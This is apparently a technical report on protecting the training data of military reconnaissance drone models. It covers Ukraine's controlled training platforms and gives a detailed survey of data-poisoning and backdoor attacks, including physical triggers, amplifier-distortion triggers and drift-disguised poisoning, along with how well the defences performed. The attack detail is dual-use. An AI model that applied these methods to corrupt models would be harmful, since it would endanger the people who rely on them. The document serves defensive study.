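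Encryption makes a stolen disk or an intercepted transfer unreadable without the key. The NSA recommends AES-256, the usual industry standard. But a training program has to work on decrypted pictures, which an administrator of the computer could normally copy from its memory. A secure enclave is a protected part of the computer whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read, even under an administrator's control. It would let a drone unit use a rented data centre without showing its recordings to the centre's operator. An enclave does not protect against bad training data, because a program running inside it can still train on poisoned recordings.

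### Moving data between classified networks

Armed forces keep secret data on separate networks, and recordings often have to move from a less secret network to a more secret one. They can be sent through a data diode, which is a link, usually optical, that carries data in only one direction. It has only a transmitter on the less secret side and only a receiver on the more secret side, so data cannot leak back through it.

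A diode still lets a malicious file in. Transfer software can reduce that risk by inspecting each video and re-encoding it, which removes many kinds of hidden content. Re-encoding also changes the file's hash, so the original signature no longer matches. The software has to check the old signature first, then sign the new version and record both hashes in the ledger, so trust in the archive depends on trust in that software.

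Sending a finished model down to a less secret network is harder. The NSA advises that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. If the owner applies the same rule to model weights, a detector trained on secret recordings is also secret, yet the Dunlin has to carry it over enemy territory. The owner must either leave the most sensitive recordings out of the training data for attritable aircraft or accept that a captured model may reveal something about them.

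### The ten practices

The NSA and its partners list ten practices. The table applies each of them to a drone unit's recordings.

| Practice | Example for a drone unit | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use reliable sources and track provenance | Keep a signed ledger from the aircraft to the training set | Recordings of unknown origin |
| 2. Verify integrity in storage and transport | Compare hashes after every copy | Unnoticed alteration or corruption |
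| 3. Sign revisions | Have analysts sign their own labels | Forged or anonymous changes |
| 4. Use trusted infrastructure | Check every request, even from inside the network; train in enclaves | An intruder moving freely between machines |
| 5. Classify data and control access | Hide coordinates from labellers | One account exposing everything |
| 6. Encrypt data | Encrypt laptops, archives and transfers | Reading of stolen disks or intercepted files |
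| 7. Store data securely | Buy storage with certified encryption hardware | Weak encryption that an attacker can break |
| 8. Use privacy-preserving techniques | Mask details that training does not need | Exposure of people and places |
| 9. Delete data securely | Wipe laptop disks before reuse | Recovery of old recordings |
| 10. Reassess risks continually | Review the controls when a supplier changes | Controls that no longer fit the threat |

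The eighth practice includes two techniques that change how a model is trained. Differential privacy adds a measured amount of noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single recording, but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Federated learning trains at several sites and combines the results, so allies could build a joint model without pooling their archives. The NSA warns that the computing power these methods need may limit their use.

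Under the same guidance, engineers should verify the database's certificate, which ties its signature to a known owner, whenever they open the database for a training run. If the check fails, they should abort the training and audit the whole database for changes. Checking beforehand is worth the trouble because training spreads each picture's influence across the model's weights, and engineers cannot simply delete that influence afterwards.

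The rule also makes it easy for an intruder to delay an update. Changing a single byte would stop the training run, and 30 Dunlins would keep flying with old models while the auditors worked. The owner can reduce the delay by keeping an earlier signed copy of the database offline and training from that.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature proves that a file has not changed since somebody signed it, but not that the recorded scene or signal was genuine. If the Dunlin had signed its picture of the two trucks during the flight, with the spoofed coordinates, every later check would have passed. A signed recording of the unlisted radar would also have passed, even if the radar was bait.

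The NSA acknowledges this limit in its advice on content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file. It quotes earlier guidance that these records help to judge whether content is authentic but cannot alone show whether it is "true". It also suggests cross-checking sources and looking for statistical oddities before training. An analyst could compare the trucks' reported position with a map that shows the barn, or with another drone's report from the same hour. A second Dunlin affected by the same spoofer might make the same error, so the best comparison is with a source that does not depend on satellite navigation.

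### Ukraine's training platforms

Companies that share recordings usually give each other copies, which they cannot take back even if they use signatures or a ledger. Ukraine instead lets outside developers train models on its war footage inside two platforms that it controls, Brave1 Dataroom and Avengers Labs.

Brave1, a government-backed defence technology cluster, opened the Dataroom in January 2026. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* names the armed forces, a military intelligence research institute and the American software company Palantir among the partners. The platform runs on Palantir's software and holds visual and thermal recordings of aerial targets, including Shahed-type attack drones. Its first purpose is to help interceptor drones find and hit these targets. The recordings cover different weather, times of day and sensors, according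 to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

Developers must pass a security check before they get access to the Dataroom. When it opened, only Ukrainian industry could use it, mainly because the data was so sensitive, according to *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026). By June 2026, more than 100 companies had access. Checking that many companies is a lot of work, and an opponent needs to compromise only one of them to get an account.

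The ministry calls the Dataroom a secure environment, but its two announcements do not explain how the platform keeps footage from leaving. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* notes that the announcements also do not specify who owns the datasets or whether Palantir can access, keep or reuse them. In 2020, years before the Dataroom existed, Palantir made a general statement that it does not reuse its clients' data for its own purposes.

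Officials have explained the mechanism in more detail for a defence ministry platform, apparently the one now called Avengers Labs. In UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, the ministry's inspector general, Yurii Myronenko, says developers submit their training and validation code to the platform, where the training takes place, and "cannot copy or extract the data itself". The Dataroom may well work the same way, but Myronenko does not mention it, and Macaulay (2026), in *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data*, treats the two as separate projects.

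Avengers Labs covers more kinds of target. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* reports five million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, mostly from DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system. Companies sign a licence, and the ministry excludes any that have Russian owners or managers, have businesses in Russia, operate in occupied territory or are under sanctions. These criteria would keep out an openly Russian-owned company, but not a reputable one whose network has been hacked.

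Britain was the first foreign country to get access to the data. The UK government announced the agreement in August 2026 in *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, and in September its defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses. Denmark followed in November, according to B.T.'s *Forsvaret skal træne kunstig intelligens på ukrainske krigsdata* (2026). Its forces will develop models with Ukraine for both countries to use.

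Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, cites the Ukrainian ministry's assurances that it anonymises the data, delays its release to protect troops, and has British companies work inside a secure perimeter from which they cannot download the dataset. UNITED24 Media adds that the platform follows NIST guidelines and that major firms audit it every year, but does not name the firms or give their findings. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, notes that nobody outside the system has audited the ministry's figure for the size of the archive or its claim that its detector finds 70 per cent of enemy targets. So far, the evidence that footage stays inside the perimeter comes from the ministry, which runs the platform.

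The design is sound because it closes the easiest route for stealing the archive. A narrower route remains if developers can take their trained models away, as they would need to do to put them on a drone. A dishonest developer could submit code that writes pictures into the model file. A 25-megabyte file, the size of the Dunlin's image detector, could hold 625 pictures of 40 kilobytes each. That is only one in 8,000 of the archive's frames, but the loss would matter if the code chose the most sensitive ones. The ministry can reduce the risk by reviewing submitted code and testing models before developers take them away.

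Developers also find it harder to check footage they cannot browse. A British company, for example, has to trust Ukraine's labels, and an error in them would pass into every partner's models. The delay in releasing data can also make models less reliable. CEPA, a think tank, notes that Russian crews add cages and improvised armour to their tanks, so a model trained on older pictures may not recognise the tanks. The ministry has not published the length of the delay.

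Ukraine keeps the footage only partly for security. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* that handing it over would be a one-time transaction, whereas controlled access makes partners come back for new data. One centre in the ministry manages the datasets and can change or withdraw a partner's access. Withdrawing access stops further training, but the partner keeps any models it has already taken home.

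### The golden record and licensed footage

The US Air Force is trying to protect training data by putting it in one place. In GovCIO Media's *Air Force, Coast Guard Talk Data Security Efforts for AI Development*, Darek Kitlinski, technology chief of the service's personnel branch, describes a "golden record", a central repository protected separately from other training data. Staff from across the organisation would run their models on it, while the Air Force monitors it for poisoning and other changes.

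Kitlinski's branch handles personnel matters, and nothing in the description suggests that the golden record includes recordings from aircraft, but the idea would be fairly easy to apply to them. One well-guarded archive is easier to monitor than twenty small ones, but an intruder who alters it unnoticed affects every model that uses it. A battlefield archive would also need frequent new versions, each with its own digital signature, so that its models keep up with changes in the opponent's equipment.

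GovCIO Media also reports a warning from Daniel Rogers, the Coast Guard's deputy chief data and AI officer, that members of the service had uploaded terabytes of data to the commercial version of ChatGPT because the Coast Guard gave them no tools of its own. A drone unit's analysts would likely find similar shortcuts if they had to wait days for data from a secure archive.

Licensing footage to a company gives the owner less control if the company receives its own copy. Hale reported that Enabled Intelligence would use 500,000 hours of Ukrainian video, a quarter of the two million hours that an analyst quoted by Macaulay thought Ukraine had gathered by late 2024. At the Dunlin's video rate, the 500,000 hours would fill 1.8 petabytes, or 90 hard disks of 20 terabytes. Once a company has the disks, the owner has to rely on a contract and the company's security. However, the company can inspect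 the footage and correct its labels, which developers who only submit code may be unable to do.

### Labelling firms and pretrained models

Many organisations pay outside firms to label their recordings. The NSA advises buyers of outside data to check it before accepting it, digitally sign it on arrival and consider requiring a formal certificate that it contains no known compromised data. The certificate is considerably weaker because it covers only known compromises, so an honest firm could sign it in good faith without knowing that a dishonest employee had tampered with the data.

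The owner can test the labels by mixing in pictures whose correct labels it knows. Suppose 1 per cent of the pictures are such tests, the labellers cannot tell which, and a dishonest one mislabels 300 pictures of one kind of truck. On average three of the 300 would be tests, and the chance that none would be is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Honest labellers make mistakes too, so the owner might overlook three errors unless it noticed that they all involved the same kind of truck. The tests also have to include that kind of truck, which is difficult when the opponent has only just begun to use it.

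When engineers download a pretrained model and train it further on their own recordings, they bring in data that the owner never sees, often pictures from the web. Many web datasets are lists of links, some of which point to expired domains. Anyone who buys such a domain can replace its pictures, and people who later download the dataset get the replacements. The NSA, drawing on a 2023 study by Carlini and colleagues, estimates that gaining enough control to poison a dataset effectively costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some.

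A second method exploits sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages on a known schedule, so an attacker can insert false material just before a copy is made, and the copy will keep it even if editors soon remove it from the live page. According to the analysis cited by the NSA, attackers could poison as much as 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way.

These prices do not apply to a drone unit's own recordings, because buying an expired domain does not let an attacker change files in a closed military archive. They matter to the Dunlin only if its detector began as a model trained on web pictures, because some of the attacker's influence may remain after further training. Dataset publishers can prevent the expired-domain attack by listing a hash beside every link, so that downloaders can discard any picture that has changed. An engineer who downloads a finished model cannot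 check the pictures this way and has to ask the supplier how it chose and verified its data. Even a careful supplier can offer only limited assurance. The NSA describes filtering bad material from such large collections as "a best-effort endeavor".

A unit with only a few thousand labelled pictures almost has to build on someone else's model. A developer with access to the five million frames in Avengers Labs could probably train a detector as small as the Dunlin's from scratch and avoid web datasets, but would then depend entirely on Ukraine's recordings and labels.

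## How poisoned recordings corrupt a model

Poisoning means altering training data so that the resulting model fails in a way the attacker wants. An intruder can change files in the archive, and a dishonest analyst can change labels. Signed provenance records help against both, but much less against an opponent who arranges what the sensors record. In the simplest case, engineers collect a training set once, train a model on it and load the result. Retraining on field recordings gives an attacker more chances.

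### The attacker's calculation

An attacker who can alter some recordings still does not control the training program, which looks for the weights that best fit the whole set. The attacker therefore has to choose recordings with the outcome of training in mind. Researchers write this as two problems, one inside the other, a formulation that *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) traces to work by Mei and Zhu in 2015:

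choose P, at most εN recordings, to make (1/M) Σ L( f(x; w*), y ) as large as possible,

where w* is the w that makes (1/N) Σ L( f(x; w), y ) as small as possible.

The second line is ordinary training on all N recordings, including the poisoned ones in P. The sum in the first line runs over M correctly labelled inputs that matter to the attacker, such as pictures of its own missile launchers. The attacker wants the best-fitting model to do as badly as possible on those inputs. The attacker controls at most a fraction ε of the data, so if ε is 0.5 per cent and the set has 100,000 recordings, it controls at most 500 of them.

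A very simple classifier shows how an attack's success can depend on the share of fake recordings. Suppose the classifier stores only the average time between pulses for each type of radar. The average is 1.0 milliseconds for search radars and 0.4 for tracking radars, so it labels anything above the midpoint, 0.7, a search radar. The opponent has a tracking radar at 0.68 and wants it labelled a search radar. If 5 per cent of the recordings labelled "search radar" are fakes at 0.1 milliseconds, the search average falls to 0.955 and the midpoint to 0.6775, so the attack works. If only 0.5 per cent are fakes, the midpoint falls to 0.698 and the classifier still labels the opponent's radar correctly.

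A deep network is easier to poison with a few recordings because it has enough capacity to learn exceptions. The Dunlin's image detector, with its 25 million weights, can fit 99,500 ordinary pictures and still learn a separate rule for 500 others that share a distinguishing feature. *Narcissus* (2022) describes an attack on image classifiers that required poisoning only 0.05 per cent of the training set, or 50 pictures in 100,000.

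### Wrong labels, look-alikes, clean labels and backdoors

The crudest method is to attach wrong labels. An attacker who spread 500 wrong labels at random over 100,000 recordings would do little harm, and honest labellers probably make more mistakes than that. But if all 500 are attached to pictures of one type of truck, and there are 1,000 such pictures, half of that truck's labels are wrong. The model may then miss that truck regularly, while its average score over all types hardly changes. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, distinguishes attacks that cause errors everywhere from targeted attacks, which leave general performance intact.

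A mislabelled look-alike is a recording of something missing from the list of labels, filed under a type that is on it. An analyst could do this by mistake with an enemy vehicle they had never seen before. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026), in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, warn that it could make a model classify a "foe" as a "friend". They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, including aeroplanes, ships and cats. They removed one class from the list, filed all its pictures under another, and repeated this for all 90 combinations. On average, the models put 93.4 per cent of new pictures from the hidden class into the attacker's chosen class. Accuracy on the remaining classes was 93.0 per cent, compared with 93.5 per cent for clean models.

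That attack used a tenth of the training pictures, far more than 0.5 per cent. But an archive may hold only a few dozen pictures of a vehicle that has just appeared, and one confused analyst could misfile them all.

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker makes small changes to recordings but leaves their content recognisable and their labels correct, so a reviewer who compares picture and label finds nothing wrong. Some of these attacks cause the finished model to misclassify a single targeted input without further tampering. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected poisoned pictures from 16 attacks and missed over 86 per cent of those with correct labels. Such attacks are also getting easier to prepare. *Checkerboard* (2026) presents a clean-label method whose pattern comes from a fixed formula, so the attacker can design it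 without training a model or seeing the victim's data.

A backdoor also needs its pattern, called the trigger, to appear when the model is in use. The attacker can give the poisoned recordings wrong labels, or poison only recordings that already belong to the class the model is meant to output when it detects the trigger. For a camera, the trigger can be an ordinary object. *DETOUR* (2026) used a mug and trained the model on views of it from several angles, at many positions and sizes, so that the trigger would work at different distances. A mug would be too small to see from a Dunlin, so an opponent would need something larger, such as a patterned tarpaulin.

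*BadDet+* (2026) cites earlier work showing that triggers pasted into pictures digitally carry over poorly to physical objects such as traffic signs. An opponent who puts a real tarpaulin in front of the aircraft's camera during data collection avoids this problem because the training pictures show the real object, but the opponent cannot control the light, the angle or the label.

### Why a backdoored model passes its tests

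Engineers judge a model by its accuracy on pictures held back from training. If none of those pictures contains the trigger, the backdoor cannot affect the score. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study on testing AI for the US Air Force, calls testing against all possible triggers intractable. A five-by-five pattern of black or white squares, for example, has 2²⁵ versions, about 34 million, even if its size, colours and position are fixed.

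Poisoned recordings in the test set can also inflate the model's score. If engineers hold back a random fifth of the 100,000 recordings for testing, about 100 of the 500 poisoned ones will end up in the test set, still with the attacker's labels. Each time the trigger works on one of them, the test counts the model's answer as correct.

*Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) shows how large this effect can be, using radar images of eight types of military vehicle. The experimenters added noise that differed by vehicle type to the background of the images, and left the central region containing the vehicle unchanged. A classifier trained on these images scored 99.86 per cent on test images with the same tampering, but 82.18 per cent on clean ones. A team that tested only on its own tampered archive would have seen only the higher figure and approved the model.

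Testing the model on recordings from a different source, preferably ones its owner made, exposes a dependence on background noise because the background changes. A backdoor will stay hidden if the new recordings also lack its trigger.

### Amplifier distortion as a trigger

A radio signal carries data through changes in properties such as its strength or phase, and the scheme for making these changes is called modulation. Recognising a signal's modulation helps an aircraft sort unknown emissions. In *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, Salmi and Bogucka (2025) used the transmitter's power amplifier to plant a backdoor in a neural network that recognises modulation. An amplifier driven too hard flattens the peaks of a signal. This also happens in ordinary equipment, so a trigger made of slightly abnormal flattening looks much like a normal defect.

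Salmi and Bogucka used a dataset of 10,000 simulated symbols, which are short blocks of signal, in 11 modulation schemes. They poisoned 5 per cent of the symbols by pushing parts of the signal into the amplifier's distorting range and changing the matching labels to the attacker's chosen scheme. In tests with the signal 8 decibels above the noise, or about six times as strong, the model assigned around 95 per cent of signals with the trigger distortion to the chosen scheme. Two earlier attacks had to poison 12 and 15 per cent of the symbols to do as well.

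The attack's success rate also stayed above 92 per cent as the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 10 decibels to minus 8, where the noise is about six times as strong as the signal. On inputs without the trigger, the poisoned model's accuracy was within about 2 per cent of a clean model's.

Salmi and Bogucka tried three published defences, and all of them failed:

| Defence | How it works | Sign of a backdoor | Result |
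|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Looks for a small added pattern that pushes every input into one class | A class with an anomaly index above 2 | Every class between 0.92 and 1.13 |
| STRIP | Disturbs an input and checks whether the answer stays suspiciously constant | Much lower variety of answers | Variety of 1.81 with the trigger, 1.83 without |
| Activation clustering | Sorts the network's internal values into groups | Separation score above 0.4 | About 0.07 |

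They attribute the first failure to the type of trigger. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that can be added to any input, but the amplifier's distortion depends on the signal passing through it.

The attack in the experiment is less purely physical than the paper's title suggests. Salmi and Bogucka argue that an attacker who distorts signals before transmission need not break into the dataset, but their attacker also changes labels, which the owner keeps with the dataset. A jamming crew could not do that without help from an insider or an intruder. To set off the backdoor, the attacker must also transmit the trigger at the same time as the signal it wants the model to misclassify. The experiment was simulated, and the paper relies on an earlier study for its claim that the radio channel does not spoil the trigger.

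In *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (2026), the same researchers placed a trigger in the part of the signal that most affects the classifier's answer. They again used 11 modulation schemes, with 100,000 simulated examples. The attack's success rate ranged from 69 per cent in heavy noise to 80 per cent in a clear signal. The paper's poisoning ratio of about 4 per cent is the share of a signal that was altered, 20 samples out of 512, so it is not comparable with the 5 per cent of symbols in the other experiment.

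This second paper shows that the defences have some value on radio signals, since they caught an older attack tested alongside the new one. Neural Cleanse gave the older attack an anomaly index of 2.6, and activation clustering had a detection rate of 72 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the new attack. However, the paper's Neural Cleanse and STRIP results for the new attack are surprisingly identical to those in the other paper, which used a different trigger and dataset. The two papers should therefore probably not count as independent confirmation of each other.

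### Poisoning without entering a network

Much of what a reconnaissance aircraft records comes from the opponent. According to the National Academies' chapter, camouflage, concealment and deception can poison training data and labels even when cyber defences hold.

The opponent can corrupt labels by misleading the analyst who writes them. If it builds a transmitter that imitates a search radar, an honest analyst will write "search radar", and the archive gains a wrong label without any intrusion. An inflatable truck labelled "truck" works the same way. The opponent can also leave the label correct and control what is recorded alongside the labelled object. If every launcher a Dunlin photographs is parked beside the same kind of orange tarpaulin, the detector may learn to rely on the tarpaulin, which the opponent can later remove.

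*Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes a radio poisoning attack on a transmitter that listens to find out when a channel is free and learns from what it hears. An adversary transmitted during the listening periods, which corrupted the data used to retrain the transmitter. This reduced the transmitter's throughput more than conventional jamming did. The attack also used less energy and was harder to detect, because the adversary transmitted only briefly.

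Learned radio models can depend on the wrong features even without poisoning. Radio fingerprinting identifies an individual transmitter by small imperfections in its hardware. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) found, in experiments with real radios, that networks trained on raw signals confused the fingerprint with the surroundings and the pattern of the signal. This gave impostors more ways to pass as a known transmitter, and rejecting low-confidence answers was not enough to stop them. An opponent that controls its transmitters and where it uses them could encourage such mistakes.

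The number of recordings needed is an obstacle for the opponent. Suppose a Dunlin saves five extracts of a bait transmitter per flight and analysts select one in ten for training. To get 500 extracts into the training set, the opponent needs the aircraft to save 5,000, which takes 1,000 flights, or about 33 for each of the 30 aircraft. If 50 extracts were enough, as the *Narcissus* figure might suggest, 100 flights would do. But *Narcissus* used carefully calculated changes to pictures, and a transmitter many kilometres away has much less precise control over what the receiver stores.

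Those figures are for the whole training set, and the opponent's share of a single class can be much larger. If the archive has 40 recordings of a new radar, the opponent transmitted all 40, and ε for that class is effectively 100 per cent. The opponent can choose which modes the aircraft records and keep others switched off until it needs them. Checking the archive for tampering will not help, because the recordings are unaltered.

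### How well the defences work

Most of the measurements below come from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures of everyday things, so the percentages will probably differ for aerial or radio recordings. The National Academies' chapter finds such benchmarks inadequate for simulating operational attacks. They are still useful for comparing defences and finding the conditions under which each one fails.

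Han and colleagues compared several defences on the same task. In one test, they hid 500 clean-label poisons among the 50,000 pictures to try to make the model misclassify one particular picture. They repeated the test with 20 different poisoned sets.

| Defence | Attack success | Model accuracy | Pictures discarded | Poisons among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 94.9% | 0 | 0 |
| EPIC (drops isolated pictures) | 5% | 87.9% | 20,174 | 60 |
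| Meta-Sift (drops the 1,000 most suspect) | 40% | 89.5% | 1,000 | 51 |
| Deep k-NN (drops pictures whose neighbours have other labels) | 10% | 90.1% | 225 | 39 |
| SAGE (compares with verified examples) | 5% | 89.9% | 897 | 480 |

The attack success rates probably overstate how well some of the defences worked. Deep k-NN left 461 of the 500 poisons in place, yet the attack's success rate fell from 95 to 10 per cent. Accuracy also fell by almost five points, although the method had discarded fewer than one picture in 200. Some of both changes probably came from how the researchers retrained the models after filtering. The number of poisons found is therefore a better guide to what each filter did.

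**Outlier removal** discards recordings that differ greatly from the rest. In the pulse-interval example, a filter that rejects anything more than 0.3 milliseconds from the search-radar average would remove the fakes at 0.1 milliseconds. The opponent could still attack with fakes at 0.7 milliseconds, but these would have to make up more than 13 per cent of that class, compared with about 4.5 per cent without the filter.

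Filtering fails when the attacker designs the poison to look normal. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) showed this with attacks that evaded several common outlier detectors. With 3 per cent poisoned data, the attacks raised a spam filter's error rate from 3 to 24 per cent. Older attacks, which took no account of the detectors, were ineffective. In Han and colleagues' test, EPIC discarded 40 per cent of the pictures but caught only 12 per cent of the poisons, so discarding the same number at random would have caught more. Filtering may also discard a drone unit's first recordings of a new enemy vehicle, because they are rare.

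Deep k-NN filters out poisoned pictures by comparing each picture's label with those of the most similar pictures. It relies on the labels being right, so it loses its advantage when an attacker changes many of them. Activation clustering depends on the poisons forming a separate group in the network's internal values. In Han and colleagues' backdoor tests, it cut the success of the Narcissus attack from 91 to 4 per cent but hardly affected three other attacks, which chose more carefully which pictures to poison and still succeeded 89 to 94 per cent of the time. Another filter, FLARE, held all four attacks to about 10 per cent or less, but the resulting models were right only about half the time.

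**Trigger search.** An owner who receives a finished model without its training data can still look for a trigger. For each class, a program looks for a small change that makes the model assign many different inputs to that class. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme that tested such methods on large sets of clean and backdoored models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the results as scores, where 1 means that a method rated every backdoored model more suspicious than every clean one and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Purdue University's trigger search scored 0.90 to 0.92 in the early image-classification rounds, and 0.93 and 0.96 on object detectors. Indiana University's version scored only 0.61 to 0.71 in three of the same image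 rounds, so performance depends heavily on how the search is done.

These searches assume a small trigger that looks the same each time, so they missed the amplifier's distortion. A mislabelled look-alike has no trigger, and Neural Cleanse scored 0.60 on Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models and 0.36 on a second collection. Yang and colleagues' method, which looks for inputs that a model classifies confidently although they resemble none of the known classes, scored 0.89 and 0.77. It needed only 30 clean pictures per class.

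False alarms are the other difficulty. Reese and colleagues found that clean models often contain "natural" trojans, shortcuts learned from ordinary data, such as an association between cows and grass. A search can report one of these as a backdoor. The distinction may not matter much to the Dunlin's owner, since an opponent could exploit either. Repair is harder than detection, and the programme's teams could not guarantee that they had removed a backdoor completely. It is safer to discard the model, use the provenance records to exclude the suspect recordings, and train again.

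The owner can build an ensemble by dividing the recordings into separate groups, training a model on each and letting the models vote. One altered recording then affects only one model. If 15 models vote 12 to 3 that a picture shows a truck, an attacker has to change at least five votes to reverse the result, so four altered recordings cannot do it, whatever they contain. The filters do not offer such a guarantee, but this one covers very few altered recordings. To guarantee a result against 500, the owner would need at least 1,001 models in complete agreement, each trained on about 100 of the 100,000 recordings.

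In practice, ensembles can withstand more poisoning than their guarantees cover. Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, tested an ensemble with 15 groups on CIFAR-10. The attacker's intended errors stayed below 1 per cent with up to 15 per cent of the data poisoned, but reached 28 per cent when the attacker controlled 40 per cent of the data. Accuracy was only about 80 per cent, because each model was trained on a fifteenth of the pictures. With 500 groups, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent.

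A Dunlin would need 375 megabytes to store 15 image detectors and about 15 times the computing for every frame, which is a lot for a small battery-powered aircraft. The owner could keep the ensemble on the ground and use disagreements between its models to choose recordings for human review. Dividing the recordings among the models would affect rare types most, since each model would get only two or three of 40 recordings of a new radar.

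**Clean reference sets.** Many defences compare the training data with a smaller, verified set. Han and colleagues cite tests of five such defences, all of which failed when less than 1 per cent of the reference set was poisoned. One used a reference set of 100 pictures and performed worse than guessing after a single poisoned picture got in. If an archive is 0.5 per cent poisoned and the owner draws 100 recordings from it at random, the chance of drawing at least one poisoned recording is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39 per cent. For 1,000 recordings it is over 99 per cent. The owner can't rely on inspection to remove them, because the professional annotators missed so many clean-label poisons.

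Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, uses confirmed poisons as well as clean examples. Its reference set of just 22 pictures contained two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two known poisons. SAGE removed pictures that resembled the poisons more than the clean examples, and found 480 of the 500 poisons. It worked less well against the four backdoor attacks, which still had success rates of 13 to 46 per cent. On a larger collection with 200 classes, it found only half the poisons.

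The method requires someone to have already caught two poisoned recordings from the attack, which is often the hardest step. An attacker who knows about the method can also try to make the poisoned examples less alike. The clean examples need to cover every class. When Han and colleagues picked them at random, the number of good pictures discarded rose from around 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200.

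The Dunlin's owner can make trustworthy reference recordings of its own trucks and radars on its test range. It can't do that for an opponent's new radar unless it captures one. Until then, any recording it might use as a reference is of signals the opponent chose to transmit.

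## Updating models from the field without learning the enemy's lies

A drone unit's models would soon be out of date if it never retrained them, even though this would keep the opponent's transmissions out of its training data. In 2023, small attack drones in Ukraine received their commands mainly at 868 and 915 megahertz. Molloy, who interviewed 38 Ukrainian and Australian soldiers, officials and industry specialists, reports in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* that the drones' links have since spread over a range from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. A signal classifier trained on recordings from 2023 would have no examples from most of that range.

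The next change may not need new equipment. In Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025), a Ukrainian electronic-warfare officer whose unit had failed to jam an incoming drone said the drone's chip covered 300 to 1,100 megahertz, so its crew could pick another frequency. Armed forces also keep some radar and radio settings for wartime so that opponents can't record them in advance. Aronson, in *Rapid Raven 24-1*, cites these "wartime reserve modes" as one reason the US Air Force needs fast updates.

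### From an unknown signal to a new file

The U.S. Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2026) divides the work into detecting a change, determining its effect, reprogramming the equipment and delivering the result. The manual covers older equipment such as radar warning receivers, which use mission data files much as the Dunlin uses its emitter library. A learned classifier adds labelling and retraining to the process.

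The saved extract from the unlisted radar that sent a pulse every 0.7 milliseconds is 8 megabytes. The Dunlin's link could send it home in about a minute at the normal rate, or in almost 18 hours at the jammed rate. In practice, the technician copies it off the aircraft after landing. Analysts then decide whether the signal came from a known radar in a new mode, a new radar or a decoy, and label it accordingly.

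Under the Air Force manual, the response to a new signal may be to do nothing, change tactics or buy different hardware instead of issuing a new file. If the Dunlin's owner decides on an update, engineers add a library entry, retrain the classifier with the new extract, test both and send them to the unit. The Air Force's release message authorises a unit to load new software, but the commander decides whether to do so.

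Some of this work can happen before an aircraft lands. During the exercise Valiant Shield 2024, the American defence company L3Harris (2024) had operators receive sensor data through a cloud network and start reprogramming equipment over the air.

L3Harris (2026) announced in July the first flight test of the same network, DiSCO, with Hivemind, Shield AI's software for flying aircraft without a pilot. Several drones carrying electronic-warfare equipment flew over a live test range, where they sensed and characterised unknown threats and shared the data through DiSCO. Hivemind, running on a Green Wolf drone, used the data to reroute aircraft that came later through a safe zone, with no human input.

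The announcement does not give the number of threats or the error rate, and does not mention retraining or false signals. The trial therefore covered sensing, sharing and reacting within one mission, which is the first part of the loop. Rerouting is a fairly safe reaction to an unknown signal because it does not change the model weights. An opponent might still use a fake emitter to push aircraft off a useful route, but the effect would end with the mission.

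### Slow drift and sudden attacks

Data drift, a change in the inputs a model receives, makes retraining necessary, but an attacker can disguise tampering as drift. As a rule of thumb, the NSA and its partners suggest that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to come from someone trying to compromise the model.

Two of the guidance's own examples of drift do not fit the rule because they can appear overnight. One is a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, and the other is a type of malware that is new to the detector.

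Abrupt changes are routine in electronic warfare. A new jammer can affect every recording a unit makes in an afternoon, and an opponent that turns on its wartime modes can make dozens of known radars unfamiliar at once. Although the opponent caused these changes, nobody has tampered with the training data. A unit that followed the rule of treating abrupt changes as attacks would discard recordings that the next model needs.

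An enemy can also stay under the threshold by changing its signal gradually. Suppose a decoy transmitter first imitates a search radar that pulses every 1.0 milliseconds, then shortens the interval by 0.01 milliseconds after each update. If engineers replace old recordings with new ones each time, and most of the new ones come from the decoy, the model will have learned an interval of 0.7 milliseconds for the search radar after 30 updates. That takes two and a half years with monthly updates but a month with daily ones, so updating faster also speeds up this attack. The unit can counter it by comparing new recordings with a fixed early set as well as with the latest one.

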